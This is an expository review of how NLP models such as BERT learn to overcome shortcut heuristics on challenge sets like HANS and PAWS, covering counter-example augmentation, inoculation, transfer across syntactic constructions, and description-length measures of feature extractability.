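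Tu and colleagues suggest that PAWS needs more counter-examples than HANS because its sentences are harder. The template sentences in HANS average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 and have more layers of grammatical structure. Accuracy fell as length and the number of layers increased. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly on PAWS, to only around 90% with all the examples.

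A few hundred counter-examples in QQP may be too few even for a model that could learn the rule from more. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding 11,988 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data. BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its QQP score stayed at 90.5%. On a measure that combines precision and recall, its results were still improving when the extra pairs ran out. The failure looks like a gap in the training data that takes thousands of examples to fill.

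DA, which has no information about word order, also improved, from 33.3% to 67.4%. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score higher, so this improvement doesn't show a recovery. The Wikipedia version of PAWS is better balanced and shows DA's limitation more clearly. After training on it, BERT scored 90.4% and DA scored 57.1%, while always giving the more common answer would score 55.8%.

### Why counter-examples take longer to learn

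A model can also fail on counter-examples in its training data because training stopped too soon. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs and tested it after each one. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off at about epoch 3, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about epoch 10. The loss, a measure of how badly the model's predictions fit the labels, also fell more slowly for the high-overlap, non-entailment pairs in the training data, taking more than 15 epochs to get close to zero.

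The rarity of counter-examples helps explain this. MNLI has 727 of them, or one for every 540 pairs. Tu and colleagues updated BERT-base after every 32 pairs, so only about one update in 17 included a counter-example. In three epochs, the model trains on each counter-example three times. The other updates mostly reinforce whatever works on ordinary examples.

Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, measured the delay in a much simpler setting. He trained small networks on artificial data with two features, a heuristic that was right for most examples and a target feature that was right for all of them. In the hardest version, a one-layer network took 576 training steps to reach perfect accuracy when the heuristic was no better than guessing, and 11,127 when the heuristic was right 96% of the time. Before reaching perfect accuracy, the network spent a long time at the accuracy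 that the heuristic alone would give. Pretraining a two-layer network to predict the heuristic's feature from the target feature cut the number of steps from 1,953 to 857.

Image classifiers show a similar delay. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) uses pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. One pretrained model's average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, but its accuracy on the counter-examples kept rising until about epoch 50.

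On HANS, though, the benefit of longer training is less certain than Tu and colleagues' curves suggest. They got 62.5% for BERT, compared with the 53.8% derived from the original HANS paper, and attribute the difference to longer training. But Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got 62.9% after only 3 epochs. When Rajaee and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of 3, BERT went from 63.9% to 65.8% and RoBERTa from 73.3% to 73.0%, both within the variation between their runs.

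Stopping too early, in either the original training or inoculation, can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. A model that only needed more training on the same data would seem to have a data gap or a model limitation. Tu and colleagues warn against choosing models by their original score, although they chose their own final models that way. A simple precaution is to train the original model for longer and record its challenge score after every epoch, before adding any new examples.

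### Learning more from the same counter-examples

Tu and colleagues also tried multi-task training, in which one model learns from several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. They added SNLI, QQP and PAWS for the MNLI model, and MNLI, SNLI and HANS for the QQP model.

With BERT-base, the HANS score rose from 62.5% to 68.2% and the PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. The paper gives the standard deviation of the 62.5% score as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another, and the HANS gain is much less clear if the larger figure is correct. RoBERTa-base did not improve on HANS (74.1% to 72.8%) but rose from 42.6% to 51.7% on PAWS.

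BERT's gain on HANS was again mostly in lexical overlap, where MNLI has the most counter-examples. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on the lexical overlap part, from 59.1% to 61.9% on the constituent part, and from 52.7% to 53.1% on the subsequence part.

The extra datasets might have helped simply by supplying new counter-examples, since HANS and PAWS consist largely of sentences built to defeat overlap heuristics. To check, Tu and colleagues left out one dataset at a time. Without HANS, the PAWS score fell by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI cost 3.6. They then kept all the datasets but removed particular examples before training:

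| Removed before multi-task training | PAWS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 counter-examples from QQP | 38.2 |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3 |
| 727 counter-examples from MNLI | 44.3 |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0 |

Without the QQP counter-examples, multi-task training loses most of its benefit, and the score falls to within about two points of the single-task result. The extra datasets seem to help the model learn from the counter-examples already in QQP.

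This is better evidence that rare examples matter than the MNLI removal experiment. The 228 pairs are only about 0.06% of QQP, and removing them leaves the near misses in place. It doesn't show that 228 pairs are enough to learn the rule, since even the best of these scores is well below the 71.8% a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

### What pretraining can do without counter-examples

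Tu and colleagues conclude more broadly that pretraining helps a model learn from rare counter-examples but doesn't let it extrapolate to patterns absent from its training data.

The bird experiments support the first half of that claim. Ghosal and colleagues compared two versions of the same architecture, one pretrained on 12.8 million images and the other on 1.3 million. The first scored 89.3% on the group of test images where it did worst, and the second scored 44.6% on its worst group. The two versions also differed in how the pretraining altered the images, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap. When Ghosal and colleagues removed 90% of the waterbirds on land, leaving about five, the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained convolutional network fell almost to chance. A pretrained vision transformer also got worse, but less sharply.

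In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with biases in the training data. They start from a theorem about logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. Training determines the weights in every direction in which the training examples vary. In all other directions, the weights keep their starting values, so pretraining can make a lasting difference only there.

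Suppose a model uses two features, the target feature *t* and the heuristic's feature *s*, each equal to +1 or −1. The correct label is *t*, and the model answers with the sign of *at* + *bs*, where *a* and *b* are weights. On ordinary examples *s* = *t*, so every training step changes *a* and *b* by the same amount and leaves *a* − *b* unchanged. On a counter-example *s* = −*t*, and the answer is right only if *a* is larger than *b*. If the model trains only on ordinary examples, whether it gets counter-examples right therefore depends entirely on the weights it had after pretraining. Each counter-example in the training data raises *a* and lowers *b*, but if there are few of them, *a* − *b* grows slowly.

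On this account, a model could succeed without any counter-examples if pretraining had given it a strong enough preference for the target feature. Pretrained language models don't seem to have such a preference for word order. Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT on HANS before any fine-tuning, by having it fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences. It scored 57.5% where the heuristics are right and 53.1% where they are wrong, so it had little preference either way. After a few dozen training examples, the scores were 98.3% and 3.3%. Unlike the two features in the simple case, word overlap and word order probably differ in extractability, with overlap much easier for BERT to use, so ordinary examples can strengthen the heuristic much faster than the intended rule.

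Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their claim on photographs. In one experiment, half the training images had a colour tint that matched their class, and the rest had a random tint. All the test images had random tints. To separate the effect of pretraining on robustness from its general benefits, they used a model trained from scratch to predict how well pretrained models would do, given their ordinary accuracy. The pretrained models did only slightly better than predicted. But they did much better than predicted when the test images were upside down or had tints that never appeared in training.

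This weakens both halves of Tu and colleagues' claim. Pretraining can help with some kinds of input missing from the training data, though it didn't help with word order in HANS. Some of its apparent benefit with rare counter-examples may also come from general improvement at the task. BERT scored only 67.9% on MNLI without pretraining, against 84.5% with it, so the difference between the two models' HANS scores can't be attributed to learning from counter-examples alone.

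One result does fit the 2020 account. When the tint matched the class in 90% of the training images, the pretrained models did better on the random tints than predicted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped them generalise from the few counter-examples, and they interpret Tu and colleagues' results the same way.

They still regard this benefit as limited, because it leaves the bias in the data. In their last experiment, models had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A pretrained model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch, even though CelebA already contained blond men. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on just 64 pictures of women, half of them copies with the hair colour changed so that the set lacked the bias, made it much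 more robust than fine-tuning on all of CelebA did, and its overall accuracy stayed high.

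## Writing counter-examples and testing whether the lesson transfers

If the original data has too few useful counter-examples, the researcher has to write new ones. A model trained on them may learn the intended rule, or it may only learn to recognise the new sentences. Either would raise its score on more sentences of the same kind, so testing on those can't show which it learned. A better test is to leave some constructions out of the added examples and check whether the model improves on those as well.

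### Templates and transformed sentences

The simplest source of counter-examples is a template, a sentence pattern with slots that a program fills from a word list. HANS consists of template sentences. The label follows from the pattern, and the researcher can choose the words to rule out unwanted cues. But template sentences are short and alike, so a model can easily tell them from the original data. It could learn one answer for them and keep using the heuristic everywhere else.

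Another way to write counter-examples is to alter sentences from an existing corpus. For the paraphrase set PAWS, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that labels each word with its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation. The program rearranges words that share a label, and keeps the new sentence if a language model gives it nearly as high a probability as the original. Only about 3% of the candidates passed. Sentences made this way have the vocabulary and variety of real text, but some are odd, and reordering the words doesn't always change the meaning as intended.

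### Fine-tuning afterwards or mixing

Inoculation fine-tunes the failed model on the new examples alone. The other option is to mix the new examples into the original data and train again from the pretrained model.

Fine-tuning afterwards takes less compute and tests the same model that failed, but the model may lose its original skill. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which training a language model on mathematics alone cut its accuracy on natural language inference from about 81% to 16.5%. With equal shares of both tasks, the model scored 86.2% on inference and did as well on mathematics as when trained on mathematics alone. Even when inference examples made up only about 6% of the mix, the score seems to have stayed near 84%. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*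 (2026) reports that mixing data in early also helps a model retain what it learned from that data through a later round of fine-tuning.

Mixing has two drawbacks for diagnosis. First, it produces a new model, and BERT's HANS scores vary so much between runs that a single retrained model provides little evidence. Second, it dilutes the counter-examples. A hundred of them mixed into MNLI make up only about one pair in 3,900, so a failure to improve is weaker evidence of a model limitation than the same failure after fine-tuning on the counter-examples alone. Both of the main HANS experiments still used mixing.

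### Adding HANS-like examples to MNLI

McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 examples generated from templates, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. The added examples covered the same thirty templates as HANS but included none of its pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on the HANS pairs where each heuristic gives the wrong answer, followed by the MNLI score without and with the added examples.

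| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI without | MNLI with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

Before this, none of the models had scored above 16% on any of the three parts. All four also stayed above 90% where the heuristics are right. For ESIM and BERT, the result suggests a clear gap in the training data.

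DA is the exception, as expected, because it doesn't represent word order. Its 100% score on the constituent part is more surprising, but those templates depend on particular words. "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't entail that the artists saw the authors, while "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" does entail that the lawyers advised the manager. A model can learn the labels for "probably" and "certainly" without using any grammar, so a gain on the added templates, even to 100%, may not show that the model has learned grammar.

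DA also lost 6.4 points on MNLI and SPINN lost 3.1, even though both were still trained on all of MNLI. DA may have been able to fit the new examples only by rejecting more pairs with high word overlap, many of which MNLI labels as entailment. That wouldn't explain SPINN's loss, since SPINN learned nearly all the new examples.

### Withholding some of the templates

McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments to find out whether the models had just memorised the thirty templates. In each experiment, they left six templates out of the added data and tested the models on those six, so that every template was left out once.

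BERT averaged 56% accuracy on withheld non-entailment templates, up from 12% after training on MNLI alone. On withheld entailment templates, its average fell from 98% to 73%. Overall, its accuracy on withheld templates rose from 55% to 64%, far below the 100% it reached on templates included in training.

In six cases, the experiment withheld both the entailed and the non-entailed version of a construction. These cases are the most useful because a model that had only become more likely to answer "non-entailment" would improve on one version and get worse on the other. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

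| Withheld construction | Non-entailed, MNLI only | Non-entailed, with added data | Entailed, MNLI only | Entailed, with added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (overlap) | 25 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Relative clause (overlap) | 18 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
| Adverb, such as "probably" or "certainly" | 8 | 84 | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after a verb, such as "said" or "remembered" | 22 | 98 | 99 | 43 |
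| Clause after "unless" or "because" | 50 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Main clause beside "unless" or "although" | 0 | 17 | 100 | 97 |

The first three rows show real transfer. With adverbs, for example, BERT had to distinguish "probably" from "certainly" without any added examples of either, so it presumably learned the difference in pretraining or from MNLI. ESIM scored only 33% on the non-entailed adverbs. In the fifth row, by contrast, BERT rejected nearly everything, including the valid inference from "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" to "The banker ran".

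The results were worst for passive sentences. "The senators were helped by the managers" entails that the managers helped the senators, but not that the senators helped the managers. When the added data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT's score on the entailed ones fell from 100% to 0%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. When the added data had only entailed passives, BERT scored 0% on the non-entailed ones. The other three models also scored 0% in both cases.

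McCoy and colleagues then tested on a set of comparatives that Dasgupta and colleagues published in 2018. The model must judge, for instance, whether one animal being no nastier than another implies the reverse. HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. The added data raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. Accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 100%. McCoy and colleagues think the long pairs improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

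### Two hypotheses about BERT

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) later used transfer to compare two explanations for why BERT had failed.

Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT already extracts the relevant grammar from a sentence but doesn't use it for inference, because MNLI has few examples showing that it matters. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, pretraining left BERT without some of the necessary grammar. The first corresponds to a data gap and the second to a model limitation that more training might fix.

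If BERT only lacks the connection between grammar and inference, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and BERT should also improve on other constructions. If it lacks the grammar itself, it has to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference, which should take many more examples, with little transfer between constructions. Min and colleagues note that both hypotheses could be true, each for different parts of grammar.

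### Swapping subjects and objects

Min and colleagues made their counter-examples from MNLI sentences. They used the parse trees supplied with the corpus to find sentences with a subject, a verb and one object, excluding pronouns, the verbs "be" and "have", and the noisier telephone transcripts. They then swapped the subject and object, keeping the tense and making the verb agree with its new subject.

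In their most effective method, they discarded the original premise and paired the hypothesis with its own inversion. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" became the hypothesis, and the label was non-entailment. They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 such pairs. The middle set is about 0.1% of the size of MNLI.

They added each set to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times per set, then compared the results with 100 runs on MNLI alone. As a control, they also added pairs with random labels and the words of both sentences randomly shuffled. If BERT only needed to learn that word order can matter, these pairs might have helped too.

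BERT scored 84% on MNLI with every set. On the pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer, its accuracy rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73% as the sets grew. With shuffled sentences, it scored 26%, 19% and 35% on those pairs, so the gain can't be explained just by adding data or by disordering the sentences.

How the examples were inverted also mattered. When Min and colleagues kept the original premise and inverted only the hypothesis, BERT scored 44% with the largest set and 7% with the smallest, the latter well below its score without any additions. One possible reason is that these pairs often don't break the heuristic. The original premise in the example above, "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", lacks the word "contain", so BERT could use the new word to reject the hypothesis, as with the near misses in MNLI.

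The next table breaks down the lexical overlap results for the most effective method, again in per cent. The last two columns show results for the entailed version of each construction, where the heuristic gives the right answer. HANS has no entailed version of the subject-object swap.

| Construction | Non-entailed, MNLI only | +101 | +405 | +1,215 | Entailed, MNLI only | +1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
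| Subject-object swap | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 | | |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 | 100 | 86 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Conjunction | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 | 83 | 66 |
| Passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 | 100 | 67 |

BERT improved on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions even though none of the added examples was designed to teach them. Min and colleagues think this supports the Missed Connection Hypothesis. For passives, they think the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may hold.

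Part of the gain came from BERT answering "entailment" less often. Across all the lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic is right, accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. The gain where the heuristic is wrong was more than twice as large as this loss, so BERT got better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. On the subsequence pairs, it gained 18 points where the heuristic is wrong (5% to 23%) but lost 14 where it is right (99% to 85%), so it hardly improved at telling them apart. Accuracy on the constituent pairs changed little.

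### How strong the evidence from transfer is

A gain on subject-object swaps alone would not have distinguished the two hypotheses very well, because even a model without the relevant grammar might learn a particular kind of swap from enough examples. ESIM, which had no pretraining like BERT's, scored at least 99% on every part of HANS after training on the thirty templates. Improvement on relative clauses is harder to explain this way. None of the added examples was built to show how relative clauses affect entailment, so the model must have applied something more general than the pattern it was given.

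That general rule may still not be the intended one. Suppose BERT learned to expect entailment when the words of the hypothesis are in the same order as in the premise, and non-entailment when they aren't. This rule would give the right answer for the non-entailed swaps, prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions. For example, "The banker called the tourists" puts "banker" before "called", while the premise "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" has them in the opposite order. But the rule would give the wrong answer for both kinds of passive, and it wouldn't help with subsequences, which keep their order by definition.

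The results fit this rule fairly well, but not completely. Accuracy fell from 98% to 76% on another entailed template that changes the word order, in which "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" entails "The judges saw the athlete". A model that used only the rule would have scored 0% there. The rule also doesn't explain the rise from 2% to 50% on subsequences such as "The managers heard the secretary" in "The managers heard the secretary resigned". So BERT probably didn't rely on word order alone. Still, transfer from swaps to three other constructions is weaker evidence that BERT used grammar if one simple cue works for all of them. Passives are a useful test because the cue and the grammar give different answers for them.

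Evidence from inside the model supports part of the Missed Connection Hypothesis. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained small classifiers to tell subjects from objects using BERT's internal representations of the nouns. They tested these classifiers on pairs like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". In the later layers, the classifiers identified the roles in both sentences with high accuracy. Pretrained BERT therefore represents the difference between subject and object, even when the words suggest the wrong answer.

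In *Deep Subjecthood* (2021), similar classifiers applied to multilingual BERT gave mixed outputs for the subjects of passive sentences. This fits Min and colleagues' suggestion that passives are a weak point, but it isn't necessarily a defect in the representation. In "The lawyer was chased by a cat", the lawyer is the grammatical subject but is also being chased, so a mixed output is reasonable.

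BERT can learn to handle passives, since it scored 100% on them after training on all the HANS templates. But when Min and colleagues added 1,215 passive examples made from MNLI sentences, it scored 1% on the non-entailed passives in HANS. The added examples had a passive hypothesis, whereas those HANS cases have a passive premise. The hypothesis also often contained words that the premise lacked, such as "is" and "by". The low score may therefore be due to the examples as much as to BERT.

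A control without pretraining can also help show where a model's knowledge came from. Geiger and colleagues ran this control on their test of whether "not" reverses an inference, in which the swapped words differ between training and test. BERT scored 96.7% even when they skipped the usual inference training and trained it only on the negated examples. Without pretraining, it scored 62.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. ESIM fell from 98.0% to 35.5% when they removed its pretrained word vectors. The negated examples could teach the effect of "not", but the knowledge that flowers are plants had to come from pretraining. Geiger and colleagues still regard success on such a test as weak evidence about a model's internal workings, and went on to examine those directly.

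Fine-tuning can also transfer between constructions in tasks other than inference. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 to match people's reading times on sentences that invite a wrong first reading, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". People slow down at "remained", where the first reading fails. Training on this construction alone raised the model's predicted slowdown from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds on a second construction and from 18.1 to 48.9 on a third.

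HANS includes the same three constructions in its subsequence templates. The result suggests that a pretrained model can connect them when the training targets one of them. Training on subject-object inversion didn't target any of them. But predicting reading times doesn't require a model to work out what a sentence entails.

### Practical choices

Labels need to be balanced within each construction as well as overall. Even with thousands of added examples covering both labels, the models still linked passives with whichever label the passives had in the added data. Min and colleagues' inversion pairs were all labelled non-entailment, which may be why BERT lost accuracy on entailed pairs. When they replaced about half of the 405 inversions with passives, which had both labels, accuracy rose from 77% to 92% on the entailed overlap pairs and fell from 71% to 64% on the non-entailed ones. The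 score on HANS as a whole rose from 63% to 65%.

Some methods produce both labels from the start. Geiger and colleagues used each pair of sentences in both directions, so one direction was entailed and the other neutral. For PAWS, however, word swaps mostly gave sentences with different meanings, so Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. This often changes the word order but keeps the meaning.

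In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) trained models without such look-alikes. They fine-tuned a Llama and a Mistral model, each with about eight billion parameters, on template examples of eight English constructions, including the one in "She hammered the metal flat", where hammering makes the metal flat. On a separate, handwritten test of the eight constructions, Llama's score rose from 57% to 66% and Mistral's from 49% to 63%.

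Mackintosh and colleagues also tested sentences with the same form but a different meaning, such as "A famous emperor buried scholars alive", where being alive is not a result of the burial. Llama's accuracy went from 33% to 39% and Mistral's from 36% to 37%, when guessing would give 33%. The researchers conclude that the models rely on surface cues. But this pattern wasn't among the eight in the training data, so the models might have done better with training examples of both patterns.

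The variety of edits also matters. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) trained RoBERTa on SNLI pairs that people had minimally edited to change the label. When all the edits inserted words, the model scored 79% on new insertions but only 55% on edits involving negation. When trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples, it scored 75% and 69% respectively. Joshi and He explain the loss with a simple linear model. If the edits change only one target feature, the other target features no longer seem to affect the label, and training reduces their weight as if they were part of the heuristic. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, using more kinds of edit improved accuracy on MNLI.

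Human editing doesn't prevent new shortcuts either. Joshi and He found that the edited pairs strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. On the negation stress test described earlier, RoBERTa scored 49.6% after training on the edited pairs and 57.5% after training on ordinary examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found no general advantage over an ordinary dataset of similar size.

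A few wrong labels in the added training data seem tolerable. Min and colleagues labelled every inversion non-entailment, even for sentences like "The buyer met the seller", which presumably entails that the seller met the buyer. Zhang and colleagues used many more wrong labels. They generated 656,000 pairs from Wikipedia and labelled them only by how they were made. Human checks on similar pairs suggest that this rule is wrong for about 12% of word swaps and 5% of back translations. Training on these pairs before the human-labelled ones still raised BERT's score from 90.4% to 91.9% and ESIM's from 67.2% to 81.9%. The test examples need cleaner labels, because errors there make a model's recovery look smaller or larger than it is.

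Language models can now both write the examples and check them. In *VAULT*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had one model write hypotheses that a RoBERTa classifier got wrong, and kept only those for which three other models agreed with the intended label. This check raised accuracy from 70.0% to 72.0% on MNLI and from 91.7% to 92.6% on SNLI, at the best mixture of new and original data. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared 15 judge models with human judgements and found that the most reliable judges were independent of the model that wrote the examples.

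The experiment also needs a control set of the same size that lacks the intended lesson, such as Min and colleagues' shuffled sentences. Shuffled text is easy to recognise, though, so a closer control would use ordinary sentences from the same source with the same balance of labels. If the model improves just as much with the control, the gain came from extra training, familiar vocabulary or a change in how often it gives each label.

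## How many counter-examples a model needs

In published experiments, the number of counter-examples a model needed ranged from none to more than 100,000. Much of the difference seems to come from how easily the model can extract the target feature compared with the feature its heuristic uses. The number also depends on the kind of counter-example the researchers added.

### Four kinds of example

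Researchers often call the feature that a heuristic uses the spurious feature. For the lexical overlap heuristic, that is complete word overlap, and the target feature is that the premise entails the hypothesis. Each feature can be present or absent, which gives four kinds of example. Here they are for the premise "The old doctor visited the lawyer":

| Kind | Hypothesis | Heuristic's answer | Correct answer |
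|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The doctor visited the lawyer | Entailment | Entailment |
| Neither | The judge was asleep | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
| Spurious-only | The lawyer visited the doctor | Entailment | Non-entailment |
| Target-only | A physician went to see an attorney | Non-entailment | Entailment |

The heuristic is wrong on spurious-only and target-only examples, so both kinds are counter-examples. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) calls them weak-only and strong-only.

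They point out that spurious-only examples are easy to produce, because a program can fill in templates that have high overlap and no entailment. A person usually has to write target-only examples, by expressing the same meaning in different words. In some tasks they may be impossible to write, because nobody can fully separate what a sentence means from the associations of its words. HANS has no target-only examples, since every pair in it has complete overlap.

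Spurious-only examples don't fully determine which rule the model should learn. Suppose the training data has examples with both features, with neither, and with only the spurious one. The rule "entailment if the target feature is present" fits all of them, but so does "entailment if both features are present". Only target-only examples can distinguish these two rules.

### Measuring extractability

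Final accuracy is a poor measure of extractability, because a classifier trained on enough data may detect an easy feature and a hard one equally well. Researchers therefore often use minimum description length (MDL), which also reflects how much data the classifier needed. MDL is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain one way to compute it, the online code. Alice has the inputs and their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block she treats all K possible labels as equally likely, which costs log₂ K bits per label. Alice and Bob then train identical classifiers on that block and use the classifier's predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the classifier gave probability p costs −log₂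 p bits, so good predictions make the message shorter. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where S is the number of blocks, t₁ is the size of the first block, xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the inputs and labels in block i + 1, and pᵢ is the classifier trained on blocks 1 to i.

This example uses invented numbers and has 100 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The table gives the number of bits needed to encode each block.

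| Block | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 labels, no classifier yet | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Next 30 labels | 4.6 (p = 0.9) | 30.0 (p = 0.5) |
| Last 60 labels | 0.9 (p = 0.99) | 9.1 (p = 0.9) |
| Total | 15.4 | 49.1 |

After training on all 100 labels, both classifiers might be 99% accurate. The description lengths still differ by a factor of three, because the classifier for the hard feature learned nothing useful from the first ten examples.

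Voita and Titov found a case in which the two measures disagree. They trained classifiers to predict a word's part of speech from the lowest layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model. As a control, they gave each word an arbitrary tag, which the classifier could only memorise. Accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the arbitrary tags took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

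A description length also depends on the number of labelled examples, so it makes sense to compare features only on datasets of the same size. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, propose subtracting the bits that a fixed, good predictor would need. This leaves the area between the learning curve and a chosen baseline, and that area doesn't keep growing as the dataset grows.

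### A small network trained from scratch

Jha and colleagues used an artificial task so they could generate every kind of example. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the spurious feature is the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. They trained a small recurrent network, without pretraining, on 200,000 sequences, half with both the spurious and target features and half with neither. They then added between 0 and 100,000 examples with only the spurious feature and between 0 and 100,000 with only the target feature, using ten amounts of each in every combination.

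They repeated this for four target features, training 1,191 networks in total. The table shows the part of each feature's description length that reflects how hard the feature is to learn.

| Target feature | Example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 |
| First number equals the last | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 |
| Repeats a number anywhere, side by side | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 |

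The test sequences used numbers that weren't in the training data, so a network could do well on the three harder features only by learning what a repeated number is, not by memorising particular pairs.

With the easiest target feature, the networks learned the intended rule even with only one spurious-only example for every 10,000 examples with both features. With the hardest target feature, they didn't learn it reliably even when the training data had 100,000 spurious-only examples and the same number with both features. They mostly stopped relying on the number 2, but they didn't use the repeated number consistently unless the training data also had many target-only examples.

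A regression over all the networks shows the same pattern. More spurious-only examples were associated with higher accuracy on spurious-only tests (a standardised coefficient of 0.37), but had no significant effect on target-only tests (0.03). More target-only examples raised target-only accuracy (0.46) and slightly lowered spurious-only accuracy (−0.14). Jha and colleagues conclude that adding counter-examples is likely to make a model unlearn a heuristic, but unlikely to make it rely on the target feature in general.

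That conclusion needs qualifying, because low target-only accuracy can have another cause. For the two hardest features, some networks reached perfect accuracy on the other three kinds of example but failed on target-only ones. The rule "yes if both features are present" would produce this pattern. A network that follows this rule has learned to detect the target feature but doesn't use it when the spurious feature is missing.

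The effect of each kind of counter-example also depended on how many of the other kind were in the data. For the hardest feature, when the data had no more than ten target-only examples, no number of spurious-only examples improved target-only accuracy, and the reverse was also true. When target-only examples were around 1% of the data, adding spurious-only ones could do harm. Jha and colleagues suspect that these networks picked up other patterns, such as particular pairs of neighbouring numbers, that worked in training but not on the test.

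### Reading a curve that falls before it rises

Adding a small number of counter-examples often lowered accuracy on some types of example. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 examples with the target feature but not the spurious one, or 1% of the original data, accuracy rose on examples with the target feature but stayed flat or fell on those without it, whether or not the spurious feature was present. Above that number, accuracy rose on all four combinations of the two features.

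The fall is easier to understand by working out what accuracy some simple rules would have, in per cent:

| Rule | Both | Neither | Spurious-only | Target-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if the spurious feature is present | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always yes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always no | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Yes if both features are present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Yes if the target feature is present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

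Without counter-examples, the networks behaved as in the first row. The correct answer for every target-only example is yes, so adding a small number of them moved the networks towards always answering yes. This is another shallow rule, and it lowers accuracy on examples with neither feature. Spurious-only examples similarly push a model towards always answering no, which lowers accuracy on examples with both features.

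To tell a change of shallow rule from real learning, Jha and colleagues compared how often the network answered yes on both examples and on spurious-only examples. The spurious feature is present in both kinds, so a network that uses nothing else has to answer yes equally often on each. The difference is simply the two accuracies added together, minus 100. Here is an invented dose curve:

| Spurious-only examples added | Accuracy on both | Accuracy on spurious-only | Difference in yes answers |
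|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 70 | 32 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 92 | 89 |

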